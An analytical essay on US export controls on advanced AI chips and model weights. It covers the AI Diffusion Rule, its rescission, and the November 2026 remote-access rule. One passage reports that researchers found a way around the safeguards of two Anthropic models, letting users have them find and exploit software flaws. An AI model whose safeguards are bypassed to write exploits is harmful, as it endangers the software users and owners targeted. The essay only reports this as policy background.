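Entry 4E091 does not cover weights that the developer has published. BIS knew of no open-weight model whose training had reached 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that open models did more good than harm for the time being, because small companies could build on them and independent researchers could test them for risks.

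People who fine-tune a published model can usually export the result freely without publishing it. The exemption ends if the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. BIS gave a different figure, 2 × 10²⁵, in its introduction to the rule, but the text of the entry binds exporters.

The percentage is harder to interpret because the entry has two notes numbered 2, one defining "operations" and the other setting a limit that rises as open models improve. BIS probably meant the rising limit, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶ and the allowance for fine-tuning would then rise in proportion to the limit. Commenters would very likely have caught both errors if BIS had sought public comments before the rule took effect.

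### The clause that moves the limit

BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download a better one. It therefore added an exclusion that works in three steps:

1. Find the most capable published model, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Work out how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
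3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If the answer in step 2 is 3 × 10²⁶, the limit has in effect tripled without BIS amending the rule, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations no longer needs a licence. The chip limits have no such mechanism, so BIS needed a new rule each time it changed them.

The limit can only rise, because BIS specified that the figure in step 2 "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without this provision, better training methods would normally reduce the figure, and models that had fallen outside the control could come under it again.

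Exporters would still have needed to get the number from the government. They could have relied on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise, they could have asked BIS to classify their model. None of these bodies had a deadline for publishing a figure.

Step 3 compares operations rather than capabilities, which is a more serious flaw in the clause. BIS wrote in its introduction that it would exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the entry itself exempts a closed model only if its developer used less computing power than the open model would need. When a very good open model takes little computing power to train, the figure in step 2 is below 10²⁶, and the clause exempts only models that the control already didn't cover.

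DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed ones. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. Training therefore took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit of 10²⁶. An open model like this could outperform a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and the closed model would still need a licence.

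### How a company could send weights abroad

A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule's introduction is inconsistent about recipients from the allied countries, with a presumption of denial for "every license application" in one part and a presumption of approval for the allies in another. The amended regulations apply the presumption of denial only to recipients from outside the allied countries.

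Most American developers would have used License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) instead. It let them send weights to companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, at any site outside Macau and the D:5 countries. An American developer could keep its weights in an American cloud company's data centre in Brazil, but could not use the exception to send them to a Brazilian company.

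The data centre had to comply with the three security paragraphs that took effect a year later. Among other things, it had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff who could enter unescorted, and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the data centre could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface on that connection. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about a terabyte, so this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.

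Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. BIS exempted regular employees of companies from the United States and the allied countries, so an American laboratory would not have needed licences for its foreign researchers. The rule also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still send questions to a model whose weights were in Texas.

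### Models trained abroad on American chips

BIS could not have protected American model weights very effectively if a foreign company could train a similar model on American chips and send it anywhere, so it wrote a new foreign direct product rule for weights. Older rules of this kind cover chips made in a foreign factory with American equipment. The new rule similarly covers weights produced in a foreign data centre with American chips.

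Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s in Abu Dhabi. The chips are classified under 3A090, so the weights fall under the EAR even though no American took part in the training. The company would need a licence to send the weights to another company, even within the Emirates, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips wouldn't change this.

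The rule applied only if the developer used chips classified under 3A090 or a few related entries, so it would not have covered weights trained entirely on H20s.

BIS also gave cloud companies in the United States a new warning sign, which applied when a customer wanted to train a model covered by 4E091 and its parent company was from outside the United States and the allied countries. The cloud company should then ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A company that ignored the sign risked a charge of aiding a violation.

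### Licences for the whole world

BIS required a licence to send chips in 3A090.a, the more powerful class, to any country, but left the numerical thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. How hard the chips would be to get depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

- **The 18 allies.** These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips for use in these countries under License Exception AIA. They first had to certify that they would not pass the chips on, or rent them out to train 4E091 models for companies from elsewhere.
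- **Macau and the D:5 countries, including China.** The presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **The middle group.** This was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its national allocation, and then refuse further licences.

Each country in the middle group had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this was enough for about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

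Because the limit was set in TPP, the same allocation would cover fewer chips if they were faster. It would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. But BIS counted only chips that reached the single-chip limits in 3A090.a. The H20 fell below those limits, so a country could have bought H20s without using any of its allocation.

BIS created License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) for small orders. Each buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. At the speed of DeepSeek's training run, that many chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company could not raise its limit by setting up subsidiaries. These orders do not seem to have counted against the national allocation,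 because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed.

The rule's other thresholds convert in the same way:

| Provision | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Single shipment under LPP that the exporter must report in advance | 3.2 million | 200 |
| LPP limit per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Total at which an allied buyer's certificate must go to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
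| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Exporters could ship gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centres to most of the world without a licence. BIS also started to ask about memory bandwidth when exporters notified it of less powerful chips bound for China. Reviewers would check whether a chip exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second. The H20 has four times that bandwidth, but exporters did not have to notify BIS about it.

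### Validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than the national allocation allowed could apply to become a *validated end user*, a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024 and split it into two types in January 2025.

A *universal validated end user* had to have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country. With one authorisation it could build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with chips equal to a million H100s could place 250,000 in the middle group, with up to 70,000 in one country. Those 70,000 would exceed the country's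 national allocation but would not count against it.

A *national validated end user* could come from any country outside Macau and Country Group D:5, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit in each country rose from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000 over three years. BIS aimed for these limits to allow clusters about 12 months behind those it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

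These limits alone did not prevent anyone from training a model covered by 4E091. A company with 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months. BIS therefore required validated end users to get its permission before training such models outside the United States and the allied countries.

They also had to meet many other conditions, such as reporting on their chips twice a year, letting BIS inspect their records, and building server rooms without windows. They had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, so a data-centre operator in the Gulf or South-East Asia had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

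### The arguments over the rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" and protect against the security risks of AI without stifling innovation, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The industry disagreed before it had seen the final text. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reports that two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools, complained to President Biden in a letter.

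Nvidia objected to both the rule and how BIS had made it. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, as quoted in CRN Asia's *NVIDIA believes AI Diffusion ruling is misguided*. The complaint about secrecy has some merit, because BIS did not publish a proposal, though it described a year of study with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and mentioned unnamed technical experts. It instead delayed compliance by 120 days, which let companies comment first. BIS expected only 800 additional submissions from exporters, presumably because it thought most sales would qualify for an exception. That figure left out much of the work, since companies would have had to check parent companies and collect certificates for sales that had previously needed neither.

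NVIDIA also argued that the government had until then wisely stayed out of the design and sale of mainstream computers. This objection is weak for gaming cards, because BIS exempted most exports of them, but stronger for data-centre chips, which hospitals, banks and universities also buy. A hospital could have used the small-order exception, but its supplier would have had to collect a certificate and send it to BIS within 30 days.

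CRN Asia reported a commercial concern that countries facing a cap would look for other suppliers, while the White House replied that the rule encouraged the spread of American technology. Both could be true, depending on the buyer. A company that needed the best chips in 2025 had few alternatives to Nvidia and would probably have accepted the conditions. But a government planning ten years ahead had a reason to support a Chinese or domestic supplier, because BIS had set allocations only to 2027 and could change them by another interim rule.

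The rule would partly have helped large American cloud companies, because universal status would have let them build in the middle group on a scale that local competitors could reach only with their own authorisation. In exchange, BIS would have controlled where they could grow. They would have had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre and keep 75 per cent of their computing power outside the middle group, which a company that did most of its business there could not have done. BIS justified the percentage limits by arguing that the largest clusters should stay where the risk of theft or misuse was low. But the risk of theft also depends on how well a company guards a building, and BIS already required strict security from validated companies.

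The middle group had the best grounds for complaint. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, although the EU is a single market in which goods normally move freely. A German company could buy chips for Munich under License Exception AIA, but needed a licence or validated status for a large data centre in Warsaw. Israel, which BIS had left out of the 2023 licence requirement, now faced a cap. India, with more than a billion people, had the same allocation as Luxembourg. BIS said it had listed countries whose governments took steps to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI in the common interest. It did not explain which of these criteria Poland or Portugal had failed to meet. BIS responded to the complaint about size by saying that governments could negotiate a larger allocation and companies could seek validated status.

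The Bureau of Industry and Security later dropped the assumption behind the worldwide caps that it had to license sales to nearly all third countries, but it kept the argument that chips are diverted through them. Its November 2026 rule again required licences for chips going to places outside the older lists of countries of concern, but named only five: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempted American companies there if exporters reported the sales.

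### Was training compute a good proxy for danger?

BIS based its threshold on research showing that models improve with more computing power. It acknowledged the main condition, that this holds "given a fixed model architecture", but developers change their architectures all the time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published in 2025, reports DeepSeek's calculation that its model needed about 250 billion operations per token in training, while Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion weights, needed about 2,450 billion. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, so a threshold in operations would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

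The operation count in 4E091 also excludes computation done after training ends, even though a developer can often get better answers from the same weights by letting a model work longer on each problem.

The threshold would have let developers know months ahead whether they needed a licence, because they set a budget of operations before they start training. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. The threshold also kept small developers out of the system, since few companies could afford 10²⁶ operations in January 2025. But BIS noted that the leading developers were increasing their computing power several times over each year. If that power grew fourfold each year, a model at the limit would use a sixteenth of it after two years. The control would then have covered many ordinary closed models, unless the open-weight clause raised the limit.

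*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, criticises the control on different grounds, comparing it to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". Under 4E091, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted company in Brazil, but not to publish them openly. The essay acknowledges that nobody has a workable solution, since published weights cannot be recalled and American courts have protected computer code as speech. BIS had accepted this gap because the best open models were weaker at the time, so its case for controlling closed weights depended on closed models staying ahead.

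In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two AI models without using a compute threshold. It sent the American developer Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without the safeguards, users could have the models find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them.

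The AI Diffusion Rule would not have dealt with this danger, however many operations Anthropic had used, because it controlled where companies kept the weights but did not restrict access over the internet. The letter treated that access as an export and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 on 26 June and ended the control entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

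The letter targeted what the models could do, as BIS had wanted to in 2025. But it arrived after people were already using them, and other developers could not tell from it whether their own models were next. A compute threshold would have given them that warning, but it would also have covered harmless models and missed efficient ones. BIS could combine the two by using training compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which need a licence. As a step in this direction, Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in 0Y521, a temporary entry on the control list, where every developer could read them.

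## How was the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn, and what was the law in the meantime?

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, but it did not delete the rule's text from the EAR until 19 November 2026. The announcement and the instruction to staff made the rule safer to break but did not change the law. For eighteen months, the regulations still required licences for advanced chips worldwide, although BIS had promised not to ask for most of them.

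### The announcement

BIS released two versions of its announcement. GAO noticed that a PDF dated 12 May described the rescission as "initiated", while the web page of 13 May described it as "announced". Commerce later told GAO that it had started the rescission process but had taken no final action. Many companies could easily have missed that the rescission was not final, because their lawyers' alerts had titles such as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

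BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The industry and the middle group of countries had made the same complaints. BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights. Some AI companies had publicly supported the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

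BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and a replacement rule "in the future", but gave no date for either. In its entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, which Chemical Facility Security News quotes, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule's changes and issue a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. The draft that it sent to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew in March was meant to do this. A year after the announcement, BIS had published neither regulation.

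### Guidance on Huawei, training and diversion

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also issued three guidance documents in which it interpreted the older controls more strictly. Guidance doesn't amend the EAR, but BIS uses it to tell companies what it may treat as a violation.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) dealt with Chinese chips that meet the thresholds in 3A090. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. BIS reasoned that the chips fell under the EAR because companies had designed them with American software or made them with American equipment, and that the companies had probably broken US export controls in doing so. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, store or use an item while knowing of such a violation. A data centre in Malaysia that installed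 Ascend chips could therefore face American penalties even if no American had taken part.

BIS first worded this warning more strongly in its press release but later removed that language, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported. In the guidance, BIS still presumed that the listed chips were restricted. China called the guidance an attempt to ban its chips worldwide and threatened legal action against companies that complied. A multinational with business in both countries could get into trouble with one government by obeying the other.

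The policy statement on training concerned companies that rent out computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that suppliers would have needed a licence to ship to it. BIS (2025) presented the new statement as an update to such opinions. The agency warned that training AI models on advanced chips could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries, and that some activities might therefore need a licence.

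In one example that Steptoe summarises, an exporter sells chips to a data-centre provider, knowing that the provider will train models for a company headquartered in China. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so the exporter could not simply avoid asking. BIS could also blacklist a foreign company for such training even if the company had broken no rule. But the statement used the word "may" and gave no amount of computing power at which a licence became necessary, so a cloud company with a Chinese customer had to guess whether an ordinary commercial chatbot was covered.

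The last document listed eleven warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, along with checks for exporters to make on new customers and data centres.

### A rule in force that BIS did not enforce

GAO wrote in a May 2026 decision that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect until Commerce completed a rulemaking to remove it. In the same decision, GAO classed the non-enforcement instruction as a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

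Commerce had argued that its press release was only a first step, citing the test courts use to decide when an agency's action is final enough to sue over. GAO replied that this test has no bearing on Congress's power to review rules. GAO also compared the press release with an Education Department policy that spared student borrowers certain penalties for missed payments over twelve months. That policy had only postponed enforcement, since borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to accrue. BIS, by contrast, had set aside licensing and reporting duties for everyone, with no end date. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which undercut its claim that this was an internal matter.

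GAO can't force an agency to comply, and BIS did not resume enforcement. But Pillsbury pointed out that companies had no legally valid exemption from the rule, and that the limitation period for export violations is five years. In principle, a later administration could have until June 2030 to pursue an unlicensed sale made in June 2025. A company that had relied on BIS's own press release would have a good defence, so the risk was probably small for an ordinary sale, such as one to a Polish university.

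Working out which requirements BIS had stopped enforcing was harder. The November 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and for their foreign subsidiaries, was in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful chips (3A090.a) to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. The part covering the weaker chips (3A090.b) stayed in section 744.23.

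When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it appeared to have stopped enforcing this older one too. On this reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could get H100s more easily than the weaker 3A090.b chips. The only text that clearly required a licence for the H100s was now in the provision that BIS had promised not to enforce, while the old requirement in section 744.23 still plainly applied to the weaker chips.

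An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS responded two days later with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the agency was still enforcing the 2023 requirement because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that officials spent the following week disputing in private whether their policy had left a gap. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* treated the gap as real and noted that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it.

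BIS's argument was reasonable, since it objected to the 2025 rule and not the 2023 one. But an exporter would not have learned this from the May 2025 press release. BIS had told staff not to enforce the 2025 rule and had made no exception for the older requirement that the rule now contained.

The guidance also left unclear whether an exporter needed a licence if it didn't know about the buyer's Chinese headquarters or parent. Section 744.23 required a licence only if the exporter knew, but section 742.6 has no such condition. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* concluded that BIS could now penalise an exporter who had honestly failed to discover the parent company. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* instead described the position as effectively a return to the 2023 control on users. The guidance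 cites section 742.6, which supports Hogan Lovells' reading.

Baker McKenzie also summarised the non-enforcement policy as covering 3A090.a chips going anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. That would include sales to Saudi companies in Saudi Arabia, which had needed a licence since 2023. BIS probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the guidance it said its policy applied to the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". A careful exporter would have applied for the licence anyway.

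BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips already delivered "until further notice", if they otherwise followed the EAR. BIS did not define a bona fide operator.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS finally changed the text with its interim final rule on remote access. Because of an executive order, the rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, but it concerns the same chips in 3A090.

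Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists what BIS deleted, including the worldwide licence requirement, the country allocations, License Exceptions AIA and LPP, and every provision on model weights. BIS kept two other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which lets companies move controlled chips between countries for development, production and storage without applying for a licence each time. BIS had more reason to keep it because the new rule added a licence requirement for Malaysia, where many chip companies package and test their products.

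The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, that rule brought a foreign-made chip under the EAR only if the chip was going to certain countries or companies. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so under the narrower scope BIS would have had difficulty controlling one shipped directly from there to a German data centre with Chinese customers.

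| Provision | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licence for 3A090.a chips | In the EAR, but not enforced for most sales | Removed |
| Licence for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operate | In the EAR and, according to BIS, enforced | Still required |
| Country allocations, AIA and LPP | In the EAR, but not applied | Removed |
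| Control on model weights (4E091) | In the EAR, but not enforced | Removed |
| License Exception ACM | In the EAR, with uncertain status | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips | In the EAR, with uncertain status | Kept |

BIS restored the earlier licence requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. A local company in any of these five countries now needs a licence for chips it could have bought without one in 2024. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter reports the sale. According to Gayed, monthly reporting starts on 1 December 2026.

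The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to impose import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system on countries that tolerate evasion.

### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

The main addition is section 744.24, which deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

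The rule's control applies to the chips, though some coverage, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. BIS defined significant as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. The control therefore seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia with a Chinese customer, since no chip leaves the country.

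An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 759 of them stay just below the limit and 760 exceed it. The number falls as chips get faster:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips a data centre can provide without exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

Nvidia sells some of its newer chips in systems of 72. If each chip has the TPP of a B200, it takes five such systems to exceed the limit.

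This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading developers. The 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, almost three times the limit. At the pace of that training run, 759 H100s would take roughly twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could repeat the run itself in about five months. The limit therefore restricts work on the largest models much more than work on efficient ones.

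BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that operators can't stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance work between them over a network. For example, if an operator provides 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites, each site has an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million. If the sites are linked, their total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

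Sites that are not linked apparently count separately. This makes sense for training, since chips that can't exchange results can't easily train one model together. It makes less sense for answering users' questions, because a company can run a copy of its finished model at each site. BIS said it was concerned with both training and running advanced models.

The limit also counts only chips in 3A090 and related entries. The H20 is outside 3A090, so a data centre in Thailand could apparently rent thousands of H20s to a Chinese company.

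The control is strict in other respects. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully buys 1,000 H100s for local customers and later moves 800 of them to a Chinese customer. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.6 million, and the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if someone else imported them. A company also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR's *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign products that contain small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on it here.

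BIS reviews applications case by case. Its January 2026 rule left in place a presumption of denial for chips going to data centres that Chinese companies own abroad. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a large cluster in Malaysia than of buying one there, perhaps because an independent operator can cut off a tenant.

### Recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to companies that need many chips for these systems, such as ByteDance, which created TikTok.

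The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same H100 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. Exporters and data centres therefore have to find out what their customers are running, as well as who owns those customers. TPP doesn't help them check use, because it measures only what a chip can do.

### Existing services and past deployments

Many data centres already had Chinese customers when BIS published the rule. Those that provided these customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough, so operators depend on BIS to decide in time. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to correct the limit or the definition of linked data centres before the deadline. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have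 until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Operators that miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS did not specify the restrictions, but losing the ability to buy new chips would badly hurt an operator that needs them every year or two.

The rule also includes statements about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". Operators can cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. Wiley concluded that, before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving Chinese users remote access. BIS can cite its May 2025 policy statement, which warned that chips for training Chinese models might need a licence. But that warning concerned military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and BIS would have to connect a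 particular customer to one of those uses.

The operators seem to have the better argument for ordinary commercial customers, particularly before May 2025. BIS would have had much less need for section 744.24 if the earlier opinions had already left it free to require licences for all such services. The answer matters because General Prohibition 10 covers continued use, so if BIS decided that an exporter had delivered chips to a data centre unlawfully in 2024, an operator that knew of the violation could itself be in violation by running them today.

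### Fewer ways around the foundry presumption

BIS also limited how foundries and packaging companies could overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. Before this change, they could do so by attesting that the chip had a low transistor count, even if BIS had never vetted its designer.

The November rule removes some of these options for unvetted designers that are based, or have parent companies, in places where advanced chips need a licence. BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries in the same rule, so a start-up designing phone processors in Singapore may now have more trouble getting them made than one in Germany. BIS wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

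The new restriction may be a response to the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reported that the same gap also let such subsidiaries buy advanced AI chips from TSMC. Designers can become vetted by applying to BIS, so the restriction pushes them to deal directly with the government.

### What now governs model weights

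BIS deleted the control list's entry for model weights (4E091), along with the rule covering weights trained abroad on American chips, the warning sign for cloud companies, the definition of "model weights" and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, but the November rule replaces only the controls on chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule created the first export controls on model weights, so the law on weights has presumably returned to what it was before January 2025. Published weights are outside the EAR. An American developer's unpublished weights probably fall under EAR99, the EAR's category for items without their own entry. A developer can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations such as Cuba, to many blacklisted companies, or for uses such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.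 These limits do not automatically exclude an ordinary commercial company in China.

BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter telling it that it needs a licence, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, when 4E091 was still in the EAR. A developer that wants to send a powerful closed model abroad now has no published threshold to check, and may not learn that it needs a licence until it receives a letter.

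## Did fast revision close the gaps in time?

BIS can put a new chip limit into force within days of releasing it. Even so, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China for almost a year before BIS stopped it, and then sold the H20 there for more than a year. Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad for over three and a half years. Each period in the table runs from the date the workaround was public knowledge to the date a new control took effect.

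| Gap | Publicly known by | New control took effect | Time open | Time from release to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 7 November 2022 | 23 October 2023, for Nvidia | 350 days | 6 days |
| H20 | 9 November 2023 | 9 April 2025 | 517 days | None (letter) |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 9 March 2023 | 19 November 2026 | 1,351 days | 3 days |

The first row uses the date of the A800, which appeared before the H800. BIS may have learned of some workarounds before the public did, so the true delays could be longer. Two of the gaps did not fully close. Officials began granting licences for the H20 in the summer of 2025, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

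If BIS had proposed these controls first, with 60 days for comments and another 30 before they took effect, each would have taken at least three months longer. But in every case, much more than three months had passed before BIS released anything.

### Where the time went

BIS noticed the workarounds quickly. Reuters reported on the A800 a month after the first rule, and SemiAnalysis described the H20 before the 2023 limits took effect. Raimondo warned about redesigned chips 23 days after the SemiAnalysis description.

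Remote access was public knowledge early too. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Circumvent US Chip Export Controls via Third Parties* (2023) summarises reports from March 2023 that two blacklisted Chinese AI companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, had obtained A100s through cloud rental, intermediaries and subsidiaries. It calls this illegal, but the rentals probably weren't, because US export controls did not cover cloud services, as CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* explained. Google and Microsoft were openly offering to rent Chinese companies Nvidia chips located outside China, according to Osawa and Holmes's *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. By October 2023 BIS had acknowledged the problem in print.

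Most of the delay therefore came from deciding what to do, and the causes differed.

For the A800 and H800, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent part of the year redesigning the test. BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees on new parameters for 3A090 and had discussed the controls with allies. It had consulted the committees before the 2022 rule too, but this time it also had public comments to work from. BIS could still have acted sooner against the two chips by sending Nvidia another letter, as it had done for the A100, and then finished the new test under less pressure.

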